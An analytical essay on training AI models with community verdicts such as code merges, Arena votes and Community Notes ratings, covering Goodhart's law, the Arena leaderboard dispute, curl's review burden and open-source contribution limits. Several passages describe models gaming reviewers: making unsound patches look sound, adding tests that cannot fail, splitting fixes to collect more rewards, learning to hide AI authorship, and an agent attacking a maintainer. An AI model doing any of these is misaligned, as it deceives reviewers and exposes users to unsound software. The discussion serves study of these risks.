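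Suppose that all the contributions come from a model that has learned to make unsound work look good, and reviewers accept 45% of the unsound work. They let in 225 unsound contributions and the same 450 sound ones. Only 67% of the accepted work is sound, and sound work is now only twice as likely as unsound work to be accepted. From outside, the project would look more productive, because it accepted 675 contributions instead of 500.

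The trained model would usually write only some of the contributions. If everyone else's work stays the same, the results are:

| Share of contributions from the trained model | Unsound contributions accepted, per 1,000 submitted | Share of accepted work that is sound | Acceptance as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 10% | 68 | 87% | 6.7 to 1 |
| 25% | 94 | 83% | 4.8 to 1 |
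| 50% | 138 | 77% | 3.3 to 1 |
| 100% | 225 | 67% | 2 to 1 |

At a 10% share, the project already accepts about a third more unsound work. Labeling the model's contributions could limit the damage, since users could keep trusting human contributions at odds of 9 to 1 and discount the model's. But people who install the finished program rarely see the labels on its pull requests.

The 45% figure is invented, but it is close to the rate after training in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, which probably overstates the effect of ordinary training.

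Supporters of training on verdicts could also object that the example holds the model's quality fixed, when the purpose of training is to improve it. If 82% of the model's contributions were sound, 90% of its accepted work would be sound even if reviewers passed 45% of the unsound contributions. Users would be no worse off on average. But their safety would depend much more on the developer and less on the review, and if a later version of the model got worse, reviewers would catch less of the decline.

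### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control. People usually shorten this to "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of this failure. The examples here apply these four forms to merges.

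| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure is partly noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for luck | Some of the rewarded patches had a lenient reviewer |
| Extremal | The measure works in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones | A detailed description usually signals careful work, until a model writes 3,000 words about every typo |
| Causal | Somebody raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal | Good patches tend to include tests, so a model adds tests that can't fail |
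| Adversarial | Somebody with different goals exploits the measure | An agent splits one fix into five patches to collect five rewards |

The adversarial variant includes the "cobra effect", named after a story in which British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money. An agent that earns reward from merged fixes would benefit from a project with plenty of small bugs.

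Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the regressional variant affects any imperfect measure, so its presence alone is a poorer objection to training on merges than the amount of harm it does. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it damages the real goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gaps between measure and goal are distributed, and that the strong form becomes more likely when very large gaps are not too rare. Optimizing too hard for merges mostly wastes effort if the worst patches that fool reviewers are just ugly, but if a few of them open security holes, the damage could outweigh the benefit of all the good patches.

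In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, the person who optimizes a measure also relies on it, and so has a reason to stop when it fails. In a commons, the AI developer optimizes for merges, while the software's users rely on them. The developer may know from private tests of its model that merges no longer track quality, but the users have no such tests.

### Predictions that change the outcome

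A measure can also change the behavior of the people it measures. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default on a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely.

The usual response is to retrain the model on the new data, use it, and retrain again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, this process converges to a "performatively stable" model, which further retraining would leave unchanged. The main condition is that a small change in the model causes only a small change in people's behavior. A stable model predicts accurately in the world it has helped create, but a different model might have led to a better world.

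Developers who train a reward model to predict merges could have the same problem. Suppose the reward model learns that maintainers favor patches with long descriptions. Agents then write long descriptions for every patch, and maintainers start to see a short one as a sign of carelessness. The reward model now predicts merges very well, but long descriptions are no better a sign of good code than before. So a reward model's accuracy at predicting merges doesn't show that merges still measure quality.

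A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), cautions against treating performative prediction as Goodhart's law under another name. For example, a traffic forecast may send drivers onto another road and so change how long each trip takes, but travel time remains a good measure of the delay.

### What happened at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has been a test of a crowd's verdict under heavy commercial pressure. Visitors to the site type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores and ranks the models by them, and people who have never voted use the ranking to choose a model.

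In April 2025, the site's operators admitted that Meta had entered a different version of Llama 4 Maverick from the one it released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, they called the entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Anyone who downloaded Maverick because of its ranking got a different model from the one voters had liked.

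Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that large companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the score they chose. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before the Llama 4 release. Since every score depends partly on luck, the highest of 27 will tend to overstate the model's quality. To measure the effect, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

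LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but the critics were objecting to the practice of choosing the higher of two noisy scores. Willison was disappointed that an earlier reply from the site had not addressed this selection either.

LMArena has a better case on the size of the effect. It estimates that choosing the best of 50 versions with 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points, which on the usual scale for such scores means winning 51.6% of votes instead of 50%. The paper's much larger estimates come from a simulation and are inconsistent. It gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Neither side is neutral, since several of the researchers work for Cohere,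 which enters its own models in the ranking.

The researchers' training experiment is more relevant to learning from verdicts. They fine-tuned three copies of a small model, replacing 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples with data from the site. They then compared the copies with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions chosen from those visitors had asked.

| Share of training data from the site | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
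|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model became much better at the site's kind of question but no better at MMLU, the general test. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's terms, this looks like the weak form of Goodhart's law, because the fall on MMLU is small and uneven. Some of the gain may be real, since a model that answers the questions people ask is useful to them. But about 7% of the site's questions in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the questions.

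LMArena objected that an AI judge, not human voters, had decided the wins. Singh and colleagues had defended the benchmark by citing a 98.6% correlation between its results and the site's human rankings. But a correlation across existing models may not hold for a model tuned to the benchmark's kind of question, so Goodhart's law also counts against the critics' evidence.

The site has since changed its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a model that companies tested before release keeps a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive. If the site ranks a model early and the public version differs, it removes the model from the ranking. Companies can still test many private versions, though Singh and colleagues had proposed limiting them to three at a time and publishing every score.

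Collecting fresh votes is a good way to correct for luck, because a lucky score is unlikely to repeat. It doesn't help when a model has learned what voters like, since the model will please the new voters too. A project that asked a second maintainer to review every merged patch would face the same limit. The second review would catch patches that got through by chance, but not patches that got through because their descriptions were written in a style that persuades maintainers in general.

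### Raters who are scored for agreeing

Reviewers may also change how they judge when their own standing depends on the verdict. In September 2022, Community Notes began scoring raters on whether their ratings matched each note's eventual outcome, and new members needed a high enough score to write notes. This change came almost three years before AI writers joined the program, and Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined what followed it in *Auditing the Auditors*.

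The researchers used the program's algorithm to place raters in a larger and a smaller camp. After the change, the smaller camp's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and its remaining members moved closer to the center on average. They also followed 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change. The correlation between these people's ratings and how well a note fitted their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Raters in the smaller camp also shifted away from controversial notes, whose share of their ratings fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else's.

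Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity, in which people rate notes as they expect the majority to. If they are right, the ratings contain less independent judgment than one would expect from their number. A more favorable interpretation is that Community Notes is working as intended. It is meant to get people to judge a note on something other than which side it helps, and that would weaken the link between viewpoint and rating. The researchers acknowledge that some of their comparisons can't identify the cause, and X also loosened its definition of a helpful note at about the same time.

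As a remedy, they propose giving more weight to consistent raters, whether or not those raters agree with the majority. In tests on later data, this cut the median error in predicting the following week's ratings by 28%, but the mean error by only 6%.

AI writers could make conformity worse. If one company's model writes half of the notes that succeed, raters who want a good score have a reason to learn what its successful notes look like and approve similar ones. The model would then receive high ratings partly because raters expected it to. Nobody has yet tested whether this happens.

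### Passing the tests and getting merged

Developers widely use automated tests for code as training rewards, so these tests have already been under the kind of pressure that merges would face. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with a fuller review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation.

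This is a very small sample, but it fits with the larger study in which maintainers rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. In that study, METR also found that between mid-2024 and late 2025, agents' test scores rose about 10 percentage points a year faster than their scores with maintainers, after adjusting for how often maintainers accepted human patches. Goodhart's law would predict this widening gap if developers were training on similar tests, but METR considers the trend weak evidence. It shrinks to about 4 points a year, well within the margin of error, when only the leading model at each date is included, and it reversed in one of the three projects.

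Maintainers' decisions about what to merge add information that test results don't provide. Some of that information may remain only because few models have learned to get their code merged. A developer that starts training on merges makes those decisions less informative, and other developers and users can't restore the lost information by being more careful.

### Archives shaped by earlier models

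The damage can outlast a training run because the contributions stay in the record. When a maintainer is fooled into merging a bad patch, later models learn from the code as an example of good work and from the merge as an example of a successful pull request. Training on archives burdens volunteers less than any other way of learning from their verdicts, so a live training run that distorts the archive makes the least intrusive option worse for every other AI developer.

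Selection can also magnify a small bias. Suppose half of all contributions have confident descriptions, and reviewers accept 60% of those but only 40% of equally good contributions with plain ones. Then 60% of the accepted contributions have confident descriptions. If the next model copies the accepted work and reviewers keep the same preference, the share rises to 69%, then 77%, and reaches 98% after ten rounds. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves this tendency in general. When a model retrains only on outputs that people have selected, it comes to maximize whatever they were selecting for, and its outputs stop varying in how well they satisfy that preference.

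That proof treats people's preferences as fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops this assumption, because what people see affects what they later want. A maintainer who reads confident descriptions all day may start to find plain ones amateurish, which would speed up the process, or may get sick of the confident ones, which would slow it down.

New human work also slows it down. If half of the training data in each round came from people, and half of those people wrote confidently, the share in the example would settle at about 59% instead of 98%. Evidence is mixed on whether new data can stop a loss of variety. In experiments from *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023), a model's outputs became more alike over repeated rounds of training, and fresh data slowed this but didn't stop it. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't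 Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes switching between conflicting preferences from one round to the next. For example, a coding model could alternate between projects with different standards instead of learning one compromise between them.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is much more optimistic about such loops. In the simplest version, the outcome has one part that doesn't depend on the model and another that echoes the model's last prediction:

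next prediction = stable signal + β × last prediction

The number β measures how strongly people follow the model. Suppose β is 0.5, and the model starts by giving 1 point of credit for correct code and 1 point for bullet points in the description. Maintainers care about correctness whatever the model predicts, so correctness has a stable signal of 1. They have no lasting interest in bullet points, so bullet points have a stable signal of 0. The credit for bullet points falls to 0.5, then 0.25, and approaches 0. The credit for correctness rises to 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2. If β is above 1, the credit for passing fashions like bullet points grows instead of fading, but Hardt proves that a large enough penalty on big predictions makes the process settle on the stable signal. The same analysis helps explain why language models can stay stable when they train on a mixture of human and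 machine-made text.

The result is encouraging if the stable signal is quality. But the signal includes anything reviewers reliably prefer, so if they have always slightly favored a confident tone, retraining will preserve that too. The model in Hardt's equation also only predicts the verdict, whereas a model rewarded according to verdicts is trained toward whatever raises them, and can find weaknesses that no earlier contributor had exploited.

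### Can reviewers keep up?

The most serious objection is that contributors have always tailored their work to communities' verdicts. Companies polish their own Wikipedia articles, and job seekers pad their GitHub profiles with trivial patches. Editors and maintainers learned to recognize both. Exposing weak review can also strengthen it. The kernel's developers found dozens of honest mistakes when they reread the University of Minnesota's patches, and Arena's rules are stricter than before its dispute. Better tools help too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that flaws in coding benchmarks are easier to detect than they were even a short time ago.

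People, however, are often bad at learning from verdicts. In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) studied 42 million comments and 140 million votes on four news sites. They matched pairs of writers who had similar histories and had posted comments of similar quality, but whose comments were voted in opposite directions. The writers who were voted down went on to post more often and write worse comments, while those who were voted up did not improve. Someone hoping to get code merged probably pays more attention to feedback than someone arguing under a news story. Even so, a community that has coped with contributors like these may not have faced one that adjusts efficiently to every vote.

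Whether reviewers can adapt in time depends partly on speed and volume. In the worked example, a contribution from the trained model adds an average of 0.175 unsound acceptances, because half of its work is unsound and reviewers accept an extra 35% of that half. So:

extra unsound work accepted = 0.175 × contributions per day × days until reviewers adapt

If reviewers took eight weeks to catch on to a person who had learned the same tricks and sent ten patches a week, they would accept about 14 extra unsound patches. If a model sent 2,000 a day, the rate at which the *FutureWorld* system makes forecasts, they would accept about 19,600 in the same eight weeks. The model would also have changed by then, perhaps many times, since a training cycle like Cursor's takes only hours. It might already have dropped a trick by the time reviewers recognized it.

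Reviewers also need a practical way to check the work before they can adapt. A program that verifies mathematical proofs stays reliable however heavily a model is optimized to pass it, because it rejects every invalid proof. Reviewers can check a short patch almost as reliably if it comes with a test that reproduces the bug. They are much less likely to adapt to an invented life story on r/ChangeMyView or a subtle security flaw in an obscure driver, because they may never discover it.

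When checking takes a lot of effort, reviewers may become suspicious of everybody. Suppose they get their acceptance of unsound work back down to 10%, but now accept only 60% of sound work instead of 90%. Of the accepted work, 86% is sound, almost as much as before. But the project has lost a third of the sound contributions it used to accept, and many of the people it turned away were probably newcomers whom no maintainer knew well enough to trust.

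The optimistic view is therefore most convincing when a model contributes slowly, makes few contributions, and works in a field where mistakes are easy to find. A community can require the first two as conditions of its permission.

### The project's permission and its users' risk

A project's permission covers its code and its maintainers' time, but less clearly the people who rely on the project. If a university let a tutoring company practice on its exams until the company's clients could pass without knowing the subject, the employers who rely on the university's degrees would not have agreed to that.

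Maintainers can reply that users were never entitled to any particular standard of review. Open-source licenses usually offer software without a warranty, and a project may merge whatever it likes or replace a careful maintainer with a careless one without asking anybody. This is a good answer to the claim that every user must consent to a training run, and getting everyone's consent would be impossible anyway. But users have some chance of noticing when a careful maintainer leaves a public project, while they can't take into account a training run that nobody has told them about.

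A project could help its users a good deal by publishing the terms of the run and marking the model's contributions in its release notes, so that people with more at stake can check them or wait. The developer could also pay outside experts to reexamine a sample of what the project accepted. In the worked example, they would find about 20 unsound contributions in a sample of 200 if the review still worked as before, and about 67 if the model had learned to get around it. Even a panel that made some mistakes would notice a difference that large, and the project could halt the run.

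Those measures protect only that project's users. If the model learns there how to get unsound work past a reviewer, it can do the same on any project that accepts its patches, including those whose maintainers refused the training run.

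## The unpaid work of reviewing, and how communities have responded

Even if a training run taught a model no tricks, people would have to read its attempts. Suppose a developer chooses 1,000 bugs in open-source projects and has its model try to fix each one eight times. That makes 8,000 pull requests. If maintainers spend 15 minutes on each, one pass through the bugs takes 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person, and the developer may want several passes.

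### Why the developer needs failures

The developer can't solve this by sending only good patches. Because training works from differences in reward, the model learns nothing about a bug if maintainers accept all eight attempts or reject all eight. How much it can learn depends on how much the rewards vary. If maintainers accept a share p of the attempts:

variance = p(1 − p)

The variance is about 0.05 when maintainers accept 95% of attempts and 0.25 when they accept half. A developer therefore learns most from bugs that its model gets wrong about half the time. At that rate, the developer can expect maintainers to spend 1,000 of the 2,000 hours on patches they reject.

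Much of the other 1,000 hours is wasted too, because a project needs only one fix for each bug. With eight attempts per bug and an even chance of success on each, the model will almost always produce at least one acceptable patch, so the training run fixes nearly all the bugs, and each fix takes about two hours of reviewing. If the same model sent one patch at a time and stopped when a maintainer accepted it, it would need two attempts per bug on average. Reviewing them would take half an hour, a quarter of the time that training requires.

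The 15 minutes is an assumption. If maintainers could dismiss each patch in the bad half in two minutes, the total would fall to about 1,130 hours. Automated tests can also screen out bad patches. The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool built into phones, cars and televisions, spend no time on a pull request until it passes all 200 of the project's automatic checks, according to *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026). But an AI developer can run such checks itself. It would go to maintainers to learn about the failures that tests miss, which take the longest to find.

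Security reports take far longer than 15 minutes to review. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and is still a lead developer, puts the time at hours to days per report and adds that better reports take longer (*High volume AI vulnerability reports*, 2026).

### What maintainers call slop

AI contributions already strain reviewers, though most have no known link to training. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI work, using words like "slop" in the title or a label. They found 1,786, in 76 projects. The earliest dates from July 2024, and only a few appeared each month until September 2025. The monthly number peaked at 342 in May 2026 and was still 335 in July, when the study ended.

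Maintainers merged 11 of these pull requests, or 0.6%. We can infer little about AI patches in general from this rate, because maintainers chose the label for work they disliked. Half of the rejected pull requests were closed within about six hours. Contributors disclosed the use of AI at the start in only 13.9% of the sample, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. Two projects supplied about 42% of the sample, so the figures partly reflect their habits. The true number of such pull requests is certainly higher, because many projects don't use these labels. Even so, one pass of the imagined training run would produce more than four times as many pull requests as these 10,000 projects flagged in two years.

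Raskin and colleagues also recorded the reasons that maintainers gave. These were the most common:

| Reason for flagging or closing | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| None given | 439 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| The changes made no sense | 122 |
| Looked AI-written | 117 |
| The changes had no value to the project | 92 |

A model rewarded for merges would get a 0 in all of these cases. A silent rejection wouldn't show it what was wrong. Rejections for looking AI-written would train it to write more like a person, and rejections under an AI policy would train it to stop disclosing that it is an AI. The developer would have to add the disclosure with software that the model can't change.

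Maintainers sometimes reject contributions for reasons unrelated to the code. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (2026), a maintainer named Neil describes closing three pull requests that corrected spelling and grammar. The corrections were right, but Neil suspected that the sender, who was new to the project, wanted a better GitHub profile.

### curl after the slop

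At curl, the burden of reviewing grew even as models improved, though developers might reply that better models will shrink it. The project had paid people who reported security holes since April 2019, and by Chiang's account it confirmed 87 and paid out more than $100,000. The share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities fell from over 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025, as people sent in AI slop. Stenberg tried asking reporters to declare their use of AI, but according to LWN, people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. A banned reporter could open a new account the next day. At the end of January 2026, curl ended the payments to remove the incentive to send in slop.

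Then the reports got better. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April slop was no longer a problem and 15–16% of reports were real vulnerabilities again. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. By late May more than one arrived each day, and Stenberg was spending nearly every working hour on them, according to *curl up 2026 summary*. For several days in October, about ten arrived each day.

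Accurate reports create work that invented ones don't, because maintainers have to fix the bugs. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg rejects the advice to disregard anything AI has found, because that would leave curl's users exposed to real flaws. Stenberg acknowledges that the reports make curl safer, but in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) describes all the key maintainers as overloaded and close to the limit of what they can manage. Since October 26, the project has asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public, where more volunteers can help.

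Security reports are an extreme case, because an ordinary patch can usually wait. But the number of pull requests to curl, which had caused no trouble in January, was also rising steeply by October. In an October 24, 2026 newsletter, Stenberg complained about long AI-written explanations from people who may not have understood their own patches. The project now limits each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI.

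### A maintainer who is grateful

Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal emulator library SwiftTerm, has had a much better experience. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests the project receives. People who would once have sent a complaint now send a patch. Early AI fixes that de Icaza saw in other people's copies of the code covered up symptoms and weren't worth merging, but over the past year the fixes have mostly been "in the right ballpark".

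De Icaza has AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI review each patch first, and pays for this himself. He says the tools find design flaws that would take hours to trace by hand. This is one maintainer's account of one library, but Stenberg also reports an improvement in quality.

It is less encouraging for a training run, because de Icaza values these patches as evidence that a real user ran into a problem, and a patch from a model in training doesn't show that. The developer could have the model fix only bugs that users have reported, but two-thirds of the pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' sample were linked to an existing issue, and maintainers still called them slop.

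*When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) reports a discussion among fifteen maintainers of scientific Python and Linux projects. The organizers expected to hear about reviewing time, but the maintainers kept returning to the loss of human contact. Many had kept going because they enjoyed helping newcomers get a first fix merged. One maintainer now redoes small fixes by bots instead of merging them, to avoid giving an agent credit. Another accused a contributor of using AI, then learned that the person had written the text themselves the night before.

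### Limits on who may contribute

GitHub has responded by letting projects limit outside contributions. In February 2026, it began allowing any project to turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, who have permission to change the code directly. On June 17, it let projects cap how many pull requests each non-collaborator can have open at once, and on June 29 it let them restrict issues, the threads where people report problems, to collaborators. Since August, an organization has been able to set one pull request cap for all its projects. On October 28, according to Chiang, GitHub added automatic exemptions from the cap for people whose accounts are old enough or who have had enough pull requests merged in that project.

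A cap would slow down training on a single project. In the framework study described earlier, merged pull requests stayed open for a median of 6.5 days. At that rate, eight attempts at one bug would take nearly four weeks under a cap of two open pull requests. An agent's pull requests also count toward its user's cap. But in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, GitHub concedes that caps don't stop someone from opening pull requests across hundreds of projects, which a training run could easily do. A model trained to get its patches merged would also be good at earning the exemption from the cap.

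Caps on open pull requests do little harm to newcomers, since few beginners need three open at once. Newcomers may even benefit, because a maintainer with a shorter queue has more time for them. Restricting a project to collaborators is much harsher, because people usually become collaborators by sending good patches. Chiang worries more about the limits on issues, which are the main way for people who don't program to report a problem.

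Some projects accept no outside code. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes two, Flue and tldraw, whose maintainers prefer to use their own agents. Flue automatically closes every outside pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion. Users can still influence the software, but programmers can no longer learn there by having their patches reviewed.

These projects also weaken the argument that free fixes justify a training run. A maintainer who can run a capable agent doesn't need a stranger's model to send eight attempts. A developer would do better to offer the agent to maintainers and let them decide when to use it. If the maintainers agreed to training on the results, the verdicts would come from people who had asked for the work.

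### Rules about how people write

Most large projects still accept AI-assisted work, with conditions. Chiang cites a website that tracks the policies of 221 widely used projects. As of November 20, 2026, 24 banned AI-generated contributions, and most of the rest asked for safeguards such as disclosure or review by a person. Raskin and colleagues found projects that require a human-written description, and one, Transformers, that forbids AI in a person's first contribution. Matplotlib's rule that a human must understand the change led to the agent's attack on the project's maintainer.

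Disclosure rules mostly burden honest people. De Icaza offered the game engine Godot a small fix that had already worked in practice and said that AI had helped, and Godot's maintainers rejected it. De Icaza's team has 60 to 80 such improvements and can keep them in its own copy of the engine, so Godot's other users go without. Someone who didn't mention AI might have got the same fix merged. The maintainers may be right to have a strict rule, since they can't investigate every contributor, but the rule favors contributors who don't disclose their use of AI.

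In November 2025, Wikipedia's editors adopted a guideline, quoted by Willison, against using language models to write new articles from scratch. On March 20, 2026, they banned using models to generate or rewrite article content, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, says that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change.

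There are two exceptions. Editors may use a model's suggestions to improve their own writing, if they check the changes and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate articles from other languages, under separate guidance. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes a warning in the guideline that some people naturally write like language models, so style alone doesn't justify punishing anyone.

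Agents were part of the reason for the ban. Earlier in March, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the new guideline, told Reporters' Lab that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". The ban covers text submitted by agents as well as by people, and Wikipedia's older rules require approval for bots. A model that wrote article text on the English Wikipedia to earn rewards for edits that survive would break the ban with almost every edit.

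### Ostrom's villages

Raskin and colleagues cite earlier work that describes AI slop as a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains by overusing a shared resource, until it is ruined. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations without ruining them, and identified what their arrangements had in common. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter.

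Five of these features bear directly on a training run:

| Feature | What it would mean for a training run |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | The project knows which developer is sending patches, and one limit covers all of that developer's accounts |
| Rules made by those affected | The people who will review the patches set the terms |
| Monitoring | The developer publishes how many patches it sent and how many people rejected |
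| Sanctions that start small | Bad patches first reduce the developer's limit, then pause the run, then end it |
| Return in proportion to use | A developer that takes more reviewing time gives more back |

The existing responses provide some of this. Projects write their own AI policies, and GitHub's caps set a boundary, though for accounts rather than companies. Monitoring is the weakest point, because maintainers can count patches but can't see whether an AI developer is training on their answers. Smaller penalties are rare. Community Notes cuts an AI writer's quota as raters reject its notes, but the kernel's developers went straight to banning a university and rereading its patches.

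Unlike a village's shared pasture, volunteers' time doesn't belong to the community, so the community can't divide it up. Even a project that follows all of Ostrom's principles can't promise its members' time to a developer unless they agree.

### What a developer could give back

The obvious way for an AI developer to compensate reviewers is to pay them. At $100 an hour, one pass of the imagined run would cost $200,000, or $25 per pull request, which a large AI company could easily afford. The developer should pay reviewers for their time, whether or not they approve the patch. If it paid only for merges, maintainers would have a reason to approve bad patches, and their verdicts would lose their value as a training reward. Paying for results has already caused problems at curl, where a bounty for confirmed security holes attracted reports of holes that didn't exist.

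Funding also has to come before the extra work, because new reviewers need time to learn a project. Stenberg wants companies that depend on curl to fund more developers, but wrote in May that it was already a little late for short-term help. And payment can't replace the pleasure of teaching a newcomer, which Wasser's maintainers missed more than the time they lost. An AI developer willing to pay full price for reviews may therefore do better with a separate panel of experts, who don't have a project to run at the same time.

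A developer could instead review other people's patches in return, much as Törbel's farmers had to provide winter feed. Chiang argues that outside contributors in general should share this work and get credit for it. If the developer's engineers reviewed one waiting patch for every patch the model sent, they would spend about 2,000 hours reviewing, roughly a year of full-time work for one person. But the maintainers would have to trust the engineers' judgment, or they would end up checking the reviews themselves.

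Having the model do the reviewing would be cheaper, and de Icaza's experience suggests it could be useful. If an AI review saved a maintainer five minutes per patch, the model would have to review 24,000 patches to make up for 2,000 hours. But maintainers who want AI reviews can already get them elsewhere, and unwanted ones are a nuisance. Wasser, also a maintainer, banned an agent that opened dozens of pull requests within hours and posted frivolous "reviews" of other people's work.

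A project needs to limit how much reviewing time a developer takes, whatever the developer gives back. If volunteers have ten hours a week for reviewing and agree to spend 5% of it on a training run, that is half an hour, or two patches. At that rate, a developer would need 77 such projects to collect 8,000 verdicts in a year, and the model would have changed many times before the last one arrived. A limit in hours is also fairer than a limit in patches, since a corrected typo and a 2,000-line rewrite each count as one pull request.

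### Stopping, and what stays behind

A project also needs to be able to stop taking part. Curl recently joined Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a program that searches open-source code for security holes, and it can leave. Nothing suggests that the program trains a model on the maintainers' verdicts, but curl asked to take part, as a community hosting a training run would.

*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes what happened after one of curl's maintainers enrolled the project at the end of October. On November 5, Anthropic sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs at all, and the last was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. Stenberg posted the reports over several days to soften the impact on the team, whose members worked "fiercely" to assess them. Stenberg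 thinks it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

Nobody deceived curl or ignored its wishes. But on November 18, eleven of the reported bugs were still waiting, and leaving the program would not have fixed them. The right to withdraw is more useful when a developer can have only a few contributions waiting at a time. A project that withdrew with two open patches could close both that afternoon, while a batch of 45 reports would keep its volunteers busy for weeks.
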